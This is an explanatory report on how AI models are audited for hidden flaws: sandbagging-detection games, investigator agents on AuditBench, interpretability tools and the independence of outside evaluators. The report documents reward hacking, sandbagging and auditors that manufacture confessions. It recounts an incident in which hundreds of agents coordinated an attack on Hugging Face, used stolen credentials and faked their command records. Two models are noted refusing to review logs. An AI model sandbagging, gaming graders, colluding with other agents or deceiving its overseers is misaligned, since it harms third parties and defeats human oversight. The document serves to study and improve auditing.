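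Training gave clearer evidence. The auditors trained a model on one correct solution from a test and measured how much its performance on the whole test improved. Cedar improved so much that they were convinced it had been hiding its abilities. But they also continued to suspect Baobab, which was sound, because it gained 10 percentage points on a set of science questions. The trusted small model gained 10 points on a reasoning test, which showed that a model can improve this much without having hidden its abilities.

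A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to decide whether it was sandbagging, because training on a correct example brings out the hidden ability either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a short-term precaution. The institute still wants to detect sandbagging, because it could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

### Choosing where to look

The auditors in these games could not investigate everything, so they had to decide what to examine first. Bowman read the most suspicious transcripts instead of a random sample. In the sandbagging game, the auditors did not have time to train any model on the hacking exercise. They trained Oak on examples from two other tests, saw no improvement in its hacking, and became less suspicious. The researchers later found that one example from the hacking exercise would have raised Oak's score by about 35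 points.

*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which auditors received two similar models and had to identify the one that had learned a harmful behaviour. With image classifiers, some methods identified the right model every time when the red team gave hints. With language models, the auditors needed some hint about the kind of input involved before their methods became effective.

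Software may be able to supply such a hint. A tool built by Kocher and colleagues runs a model on ordinary web text before and after its latest training, and lists the words that have become more likely. On models with planted biases, the lists pointed to about a third of the biases, although nobody had specified what to look for. An auditor still has to interpret the lists, and the method requires access to the earlier version of the model.

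### Knowing what is normal

Yew is the clearest example of auditors misjudging what is normal. They were 95% sure it was sandbagging, but it was a copy of the small model they already had as a trusted reference. They expected a more capable model, so they became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, which was ordinary behaviour for a model of its real ability.

The auditors also tried prompts, including Bible verses, that they thought should not improve an honest model's performance. They reasoned that a model that did better with these prompts might have been deliberately underperforming. But honest models sometimes improved too, and different models responded to different prompts, so the auditors could learn little about the others from one trusted model. They never found a principled way to tell which improvements were suspicious.

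Bowman had an advantage because he regularly audited Claude models and all five models in his game were Claude models. His game was also easier in other ways, so we can't tell how much his familiarity with them helped.

### Weighing ambiguous evidence

Some evidence is conclusive by itself. There are few innocent explanations for a model disabling a safety monitor and then reporting having repaired it. But a model may answer a physics question wrongly either because it is deliberately underperforming or because it is weak. This difference in evidence probably explains much of the gap between Bowman's perfect score and the institute's poor one.

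It is easy to find reasons for a suspicion when the evidence is weak. An AI agent that helped the institute's auditors read transcripts declared that Baobab showed strong evidence of sandbagging, partly because it had answered 49.9% of the science questions correctly. The agent suggested that a score so close to 50% might be deliberate, to look neither too weak nor too strong. It could have made up a similar explanation for almost any score, much as data scientists did for mislabelled plots.

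The auditors made the opposite mistake with Cedar. Its transcripts contained nothing suspicious, and its wrong answers closely resembled those of a genuinely weaker model. The auditors gave this absence of evidence more weight than the high probe scores, partly because people find transcripts easier to understand than probes. They would have done better to check how often each method had been right about models whose status they knew, but they had too few such models.

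### Who took part

The auditors in these games were close to the organisations and methods involved. Bowman works at Anthropic, and all five of the institute's auditors were members of the institute's staff. Anthropic describes the participants in the four-team game as research teams. All the auditors had technical knowledge that most people lack, and some had more access to the models than an outside auditor would normally get. The institute says its two most promising approaches, probes and training on examples, require more access than developers often give external evaluators.

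None of these games tested whether domain experts would do better or worse. Such experts might have helped with the science questions in the sandbagging game, which specialists in biology, physics and chemistry had written to be difficult even for people with internet access. A chemist could judge better than an AI researcher whether a model's mistake is one that a student might honestly make. That judgement might have cleared Baobab of sandbagging, since the AI agent had called its mistakes deliberately nonsensical. It might not have exposed Cedar, because Cedar's mistakes may not have been unusual.

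FAR.AI, a research organisation that worked on the sandbagging game, has published an app that lets anyone play the auditor. The app is a demonstration rather than an experiment, but experimenters could use a similar program to compare chemists, software engineers and AI researchers on the same models.

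## AI agents as readers of interpretability tools

AI agents did some of the reading in these games, even though no human auditor had more than five models to judge. Interpretability tools produce far more output than people can review. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. In their experiment, specialists took about 50 seconds to decide whether a feature's label was right. At that speed, one person would need almost six working weeks to check the smallest of these SAEs and nearly two years to check the largest. Researchers usually inspect about a hundred features and leave the rest to language models.

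Transcripts pile up in the same way. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying AI agents that had attacked another company. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, which Semafor compares to 10,000 novels.

An AI reader also makes it easier to measure how well audits work. Unlike a person, an agent can play the same auditing game thousands of times without remembering earlier runs.

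### Thousands of audits by one agent

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter every user, some give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and some favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy. The team trained four models for each behaviour, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

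They also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to build an investigator agent, an AI system that audits another model by itself. The agent can always talk to the model, and in most configurations it has one additional tool. At the end it writes up to ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each of the 13 configurations, more than 11,000 audits in all.

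| What the agent had besides conversation | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three prompting tools, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Forced openings, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| User messages written by the model, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
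| Answers from a version steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

(When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they put the success rate with conversation alone at about 37%.)

The three prompting tools make a model produce text it would not produce in an ordinary answer. A forced opening, for example, makes it begin with words the agent has chosen. These tools helped only when a second model generated a large and varied set of prompts and returned all the results at once. Steering instead changes the model's activations as it generates text, in this case towards a pattern associated with honest answers.

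The five tools that read or alter activations had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. The agent did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of these models on average, and no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

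These hit rates are generous, because the agent succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is correct. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model. In a real audit, someone would still have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was true.

### Why a tool that reveals the answer may not help

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool without the agent by applying it to a model and having a language model judge whether the output contained information that would identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits, which the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap". Some gap is expected because the judge was told which behaviour to look for and the agent was not. Transcripts of the audits also suggest three specific causes.

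The agent often made little use of a good tool. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the audits where it was available. When it could force the opening of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. The helper model got better results from the same methods by trying many more prompts.

A tool can also distract the agent from methods that work. When the agent could read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these audits, it asked about ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. The summaries helped with models that give in to users who are wrong. The agent found this behaviour in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 without the summaries. But its success with models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 audits to 37. Steering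 did more harm than the summaries because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those faults.

The third cause is that the agent has to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to particular laws. The SAE tool listed the features most active on 50 general prompts, and for this model the list included features for AI governance and regulatory frameworks. Because these features name only a topic, the agent had to guess that the model might hold unusual views on it and then question the model until a bias appeared. With conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits of the model trained on documents with the weaker protection against confession. With the SAE tool it found the behaviour in 8 of 16, but still missed it in the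 other half.

In a less successful case, the model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE tool listed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. An experienced programmer might have suspected cheating on tests at once. Human readers of heatmaps also found it difficult to get from a clue to a suspicion.

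Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. They also say they could probably have got more out of the tools with more work.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A more capable reader may not solve the problem. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 three kinds of tool for reading activations and found no benefit from any of them. They also studied behaviour that nobody had deliberately introduced.

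The method starts with ordinary requests to a language model. Software collects 30 answers to each request, and an AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in them. The investigator then edits the request, collects new answers and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

Misleading input names caused Google's Gemma 3 27B to make a mistake when a user asked it to explain a program. The program contained a function for random numbers, which multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down, and adds its second input. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The programmer had named the inputs "max" and "min", although the first is not a maximum. When the investigator changed only the names, to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

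The researchers turned such experiments into a test for readers. Opus 4.8 saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, such as renaming the inputs, and estimated the chance that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted an edit as having an effect if it had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as having none if it had changed the rate by 15 or less. They excluded edits that fell in between. For some predictions, Opus 4.8 could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools included SAE features, sentences describing activations, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

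The table shows how well the readers distinguished edits that mattered from those that did not, across 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. The measure is AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With sentences | With SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
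| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any reader's predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same when the readers could consult a tool more often or see more of its output. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions and settings, but this did not help.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the sentences, which are the easiest output to analyse. They took 479 edits that had changed the behaviour and used a language model to search the sentences for an explicit statement that the edited factor caused it. The search found one for only three edits, or 0.6%. The sentences usually mentioned both the factor and the behaviour, but the reader had to infer the link. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not, but they added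 almost nothing to what the reader could already learn from the conversation.

The readers also tended to treat a missing clue as evidence that an edit would have no effect. When Opus changed its answer after reading the sentences, it switched to "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. Human auditors had made a similar mistake when they cleared a sandbagging model because its transcripts looked innocent.

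Some outputs were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked about the goals of people who stream on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the sentences about Gemma's activations at that point described the task of listing famous streamers. The reader therefore concluded that the default setting did not matter. Without the sentences, the reader had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and had leaned towards the right answer.

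Karvonen and colleagues question how much interpretability tools add even as a source of ideas to test, which is a common defence of them. One of the best-known successes is the discovery of the mismatched training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. The researchers described the behaviour, without its cause, to two older models and asked each for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 put the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The people who wrote the description knew the answer, which may have made the task easier. Still, the result suggests that a well-informed reader could have thought of this cause without looking inside the model.

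A model also seems to have no advantage in judging itself. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted the effects on itself better than the other model did.

The experiment excluded editing the prompt to see what happens, which an auditor would normally do. An investigation of this kind costs about $2 in fees for the AI investigator. Auditors most need activation tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it silently suspected a test. The result is discouraging for such cases, but the experiment did not test them directly.

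### Planted and natural behaviours

The same kinds of tool had helped in several auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted behaviour often leaves traces that don't come from the prompt. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word may show up in its activations during a conversation that never mentions it, so a reader can look for anything that seems out of place. In the random-number example, everything relevant was already in the prompt, and the reader had to work out which part mattered.

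If so, success at finding planted behaviours may reflect how researchers planted them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using seven methods to plant each of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military discussion. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The methods included the two from AuditBench and a more realistic one that worked the behaviour into part of the developer's original training data.

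An AI investigator that had not been told the behaviour then tried to identify it from an activation oracle's output. Its success depended heavily on the training method, but no method consistently produced the easiest models to read across behaviours and base models. The realistic method usually produced some of the hardest. Changing how the training data was written also changed the results.

The researchers also had each trained model (the "teacher") generate ordinary conversations, then trained a fresh model of a different type (the "student") on them. The students acquired the teachers' behaviour, but the investigator identified it in only 16.3% of attempts, compared with 41.1% for the teachers. When the teacher had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, a common method in commercial training, the rate for its students was 5.6%. One possible reason is that the usual training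 data are stylistically odd and leave traces that the tools detect, whereas students learn from more natural text.

These models had only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from sabotage. Models that are harder to read are also not necessarily more realistic, because nobody knows which training method best imitates a flaw that arises naturally. But the result makes it hard to apply AuditBench's percentages to a new model. They are more useful for comparing tools, and even the tools' ranking may change with another set of models. Sheshadri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the differences among their four training methods.

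Most of the better results also came from comparing the model with a version saved before the behaviour was planted. An auditor of a real model often has no such version, or has one that differs in many other ways.

### Training an auditor

Models with planted behaviours can also be used to train better auditors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models by rewarding it for good work, though their first two measures of good work failed.

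In one experiment, the auditor investigated ordinary commercial models and received a higher reward the more worrying its findings looked. It learned to manufacture alarming results, for example by pressing a model until it confessed. In the other experiment, the models had hidden behaviours written into their instructions, and the reward was all or nothing. This auditor became aggressive and manipulative. Across the two experiments, auditors also learned to announce conclusions they had not established.

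Rewarding an AI auditor for reporting flaws can go wrong if every model in training has one, because the auditor never loses anything by reporting a flaw. If half of the models are sound, an auditor that reports flaws in all of them is wrong half the time, and the reward can penalise it for this.

Rosu and Wang's successful version used both sound and flawed models. A judge compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario and rewarded the better one, rather than scoring each investigation alone. After training, the small Haiku model scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 out of 100. The improvement carried over to the models in AuditBench, whose behaviours come from training rather than instructions.

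The researchers also sorted 81,000 transcripts by the strategy the auditor used. The best auditor had come to rely on controlled experiments, changing one aspect of a scenario at a time and comparing the answers, much as Karvonen and colleagues' investigator does. The auditors with the faulty rewards had moved towards applying pressure and seeking confessions. Someone who reads only the final reports might not notice the difference, because an auditor can report a manufactured finding in as much detail and as confidently as a real one.

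### False alarms in large numbers

Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when an agent reads thousands of transcripts. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models as auditors on logs of AI agents at work. METR's human reviewers had already marked the misbehaviour in these logs. The models looked for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and sandbagging. In a typical case of reward hacking, an agent rewrote the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass.

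The best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging at a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent logs. The sandbagging figure may be less informative, because most of the sandbagging came from models that had been told to do it. Two of the strongest models available, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs when given METR's original prompt.

At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of flagged logs that are real cases depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 logs contain reward hacking and that an auditor catches 98% of them. It will flag those 980 logs along with 4,950 that contain no reward hacking, so about one in six flagged logs will be a real case. Lowering the threshold to catch the remaining 20 would add more false alarms.

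Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suited to catching nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that false alarms can be subtracted from a total even if nobody knows which ones they are. If *q* is the share of logs flagged, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of guilty logs is

(*q* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

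In the example, the auditor flags 5.93% of the logs, and the formula gives (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 1%. But the estimate depends on knowing the false-alarm rate *f* precisely. If *f* is actually 5.5%, the same number of flags means only about 0.5% of the logs are guilty. Someone who uses an AI auditor this way therefore needs a set of human-labelled logs that resemble the ones being audited.

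### The Hugging Face investigation

The transcripts METR examined came from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had given AI agents a series of hacking exercises, some of them impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to learn how to cheat the program that scored the exercises.

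The researchers used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the evidence and pick out passages for them to read. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to understand, and the most important findings often did not stand out. The researchers checked what they could, but say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

The researchers caught some errors late. One agent had left out a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect that they missed other errors.

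The researchers also noticed a bias that is harder to correct. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Two readers built on the same model can share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

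METR also could not rule out that its analysis agents had deliberately deceived it. The researchers were relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. The evidence was not entirely trustworthy, since agents had faked the record of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers saw no sign that their analysis agents had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed.

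The investigators believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they did not have that time, and the investigation would have been impossible without AI. Their most reliable checks were on narrow questions with definite answers. For example, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one, to find out how complete the evidence was. They also compared their reconstructed times with 20 exact ones supplied by OpenAI. A question such as why the agents joined the attack is much harder to check by sampling.

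### What a person needs to check an AI reader

The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows what specialists can add after language models have labelled every feature. Three language models had written a label for each of 16,384 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and automatic tests had scored how well each label predicted where the feature would be active. Three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability then used the team's software, DECODE, to look for wrong labels and identify the cause.

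The cause could be a label that misses a pattern in spelling or context. It could also be the features themselves. A feature may respond to a jumble of unrelated text, in which case no label can be right, or two features may divide one concept arbitrarily. Each specialist spent about two hours and assigned between 85 and 106 features to a final category by hand. The software then extended these judgements to the remaining features.

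For comparison, one author judged 233 of the features more slowly, with a second opinion from Claude Opus 4.8. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and weight all five categories equally, including the rare ones.

| Who or what assigned the categories | Score |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests alone | 0.36 |
| One specialist, with the software extending the judgements | 0.37–0.41 |
| One specialist, counting only the features judged by hand | 0.60–0.65 |
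| All three specialists combined | 0.62 |

The specialists identified 67–87% of the features that respond to a jumble of inputs, whereas the automatic tests identified 10% and passed 58% as having good explanations. But the specialists also approved fewer of the good labels, 55–75% compared with 84% for the tests. Some of these rejections were mistaken, at least by the author's standard.

Most of the large apparent gain from combining three specialists came from replacing the software's guesses with judgements made by hand. Voting on features that several people had examined produced a net gain of only nine correct labels. The reference judgements are also one person's opinion, formed with help from a model, so a score of 0.62 measures agreement with that opinion, not accuracy.

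The sessions give some idea of what a checker has to know. One specialist compared two features and saw that the first responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which the second responded to. Each label was accurate by itself. Only someone who knew that SAEs can split a concept arbitrarily would have thought to compare the two features. All three specialists had this background, and they still found it hard to identify the cause of a wrong label.

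The order in which people read may also have mattered. One specialist looked at the machine-written labels before the text that activated the feature. For a feature labelled "missing", the specialist searched the text for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. This specialist reversed three judgements in this way, while the two who studied the text first reversed none. Three people are too few to prove that order matters, but the result fits the experiments in which people did better when they made their own estimate before seeing the AI's.

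A checker in the Hugging Face investigation would have needed more than knowledge of SAEs. The summary described the malicious change too favorably, and to see this, the checker had to go back to the transcript, as Sam Bowman did in the sabotage game, and understand what the attacker had done to the code. An auditor of a medical model would likewise need medical knowledge, though neither study tested people from outside AI research.

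One of the specialists using DECODE asked for a box, which the software lacked, where they could type new text and see whether the feature became active. The specialists could only read examples that someone else had chosen, so when two interpretations fitted those examples equally well, they could not find out which was right.

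## How a reader's competence could be tested and certified

The three specialists who checked feature labels with DECODE were qualified by one to three years' experience in interpretability. Current rules for people who oversee or audit AI similarly call for training, knowledge and experience. Neither the European Union's AI law nor the international standard for AI auditors requires anyone to prove that they can tell a flawed model from a sound one.

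### What the law and the standards require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them. These include systems that screen job applicants, calculate credit scores or form part of certain medical devices. An overseer should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override it. The Act comes closest to addressing the reading of explanations where it says the overseer should also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available.

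Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The Act does not define how much competence is necessary or set a test for it. A hospital might well decide that a course on automation bias is enough for its radiologists. But in experiments by Vicente and Matute, a general warning about AI errors reduced the influence of a biased AI without removing it.

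These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is a standard for bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems. It adds requirements about AI to an older, general standard for certification bodies, so that auditors know something about AI technology and its risks as well as about auditing. Certification bodies must assess their auditors' competence, and the older standard suggests using work records, interviews, observation or examinations.

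But these auditors examine how an organisation is run, such as whether it assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them, and they can do this without looking at a heatmap. Anthropic's management system is certified under the related standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is evidence about the company's procedures, but it provides little evidence about what Claude relies on when it answers a question.

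### Who judges the most capable models

The companies that build the most capable models choose their own outside judges. In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

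Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among an evaluator's requirements. Expertise means knowing how to assess the abilities of advanced models and how such assessments go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to have accepted its training. Independence means, among other things, owning no shares in the company. Expertise is harder to verify than share ownership, which anyone can look up. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

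A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff will work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the others.

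| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The inside of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
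| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, without payment |

Goodfire's staff are interpretability researchers, and of the four tasks, theirs depends the most on explanations of a model's activations. The other three will rely more on transcripts, training records and test results.

OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those criteria don't include skill, so Transluce is left to judge the competence of its own staff. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it hopes to help establish some (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

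METR has a record that others can examine. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and two three-week exercises in which testers attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. These exercises are good evidence of skill because a company can confirm a vulnerability by trying it. But they don't show how many vulnerabilities the testers missed, and breaking a monitor is a different job from deciding whether a model is sound.

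### A verdict that includes its own limits

One of METR's reviews shows how a careful reader can report an inconclusive result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or habits that their developers did not intend. It bases this partly on the claims that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

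In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or to training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

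That last admission matters because it concerns the hit rate, the share of dangerous models that an assessment detects. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the assessment, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the hit rate is 90%, finding nothing lowers that chance to 2.4%. If the hit rate is 50%, the chance falls to 11%, and if it is 10%, to 18%. An assessor who doesn't know the hit rate can't tell which of these figures applies, however carefully they have read the evidence.

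The reviewers openly described their review as relatively lightweight, because they had based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access that METR's staff received later. They also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or required redactions, but did neither. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

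METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict in May on Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, the report relied on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

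Whether a conclusion is true and whether the evidence supports it are separate questions, and METR answered both. A test that records only "accept" or "reject" would give METR the same mark as someone who accepted the February report without noticing anything wrong with it.

METR and Anthropic also disagree at times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepts that the risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody knows the correct answers to questions like this, so METR's reviews show that its staff reason carefully but not how often they are right.

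### Competence, access and independence

Even a highly competent reader may be unable to warn anyone about a flaw. The chance that the public learns of one is roughly

*a* × *h* × *r*

The chance that the public learns of a flaw is *a* × *h* × *r*, which is zero if any of the three is zero. Here *a* is the chance that the reader is allowed to examine the evidence of the flaw, *h* is the chance that the reader recognises the flaw in that evidence, and *r* is the chance that the reader then reports it openly. The first depends on access, the second on competence and the third on independence. If the values are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the public learns of one flaw in five. If better training raised *h* to 1, the public would still learn of only one in four.

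The argument for giving outsiders more access is that they have usually received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with only the model can't inspect. Of the four teams in the 2025 auditing game, only the one without access to the training data failed.

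Access to a model, its data and an explanation tool doesn't help much on its own. Data scientists in a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues had all three and still missed most of the planted problems.

Access can also look more generous than it is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees, she said, help evaluators find their blind spots. (OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.)

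An evaluator that lacks independence may be unwilling to report a flaw or unable to. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) questions METR's willingness. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw if they applied to it. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. These are reasons for caution, but METR's critical reviews are some evidence that the ties have not silenced it.

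Goodfire's position is awkward for different reasons. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

Contracts can stop evaluators from publishing what they find. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Both are allowed to tell the public when such limits affect their conclusions. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

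Redactions can make an evaluator's verdict hard for others to check, as a dispute between Anthropic and a British parliamentary committee chair shows. METR's evaluators had extensive access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf because the information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a letter with the same title, sent the same day, 4 December, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy within a week.

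The committee has the independence that Gyges says METR lacks. But even with the full text, the committee would need specialists to interpret it. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees publication as the way to judge evaluators. If they explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent and which are too friendly to the company. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, also doubts that the field is ready for formal audits, because it has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her approach tests evaluators' real work on real models, which no examination can match. But it fails when the evidence is secret,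 and outsiders then need another way to assess an evaluator's judgement.

Each of the three can be useful even when the other two are incomplete. The October review was useful although its authors had little access, and Sam Bowman caught three saboteurs made by the company that employed him. An outside hospital can expose a pneumonia model's shortcut without seeing the model's internals.

### An examination with planted flaws and sound decoys

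An examination could measure competence without revealing any company's secrets. The examiners would prepare a set of models and plant flaws in some of them. Candidates would get the explanations and tools they use at work and decide which models to reject. No such examination exists for readers of explanations, but the auditing games show how one could work.

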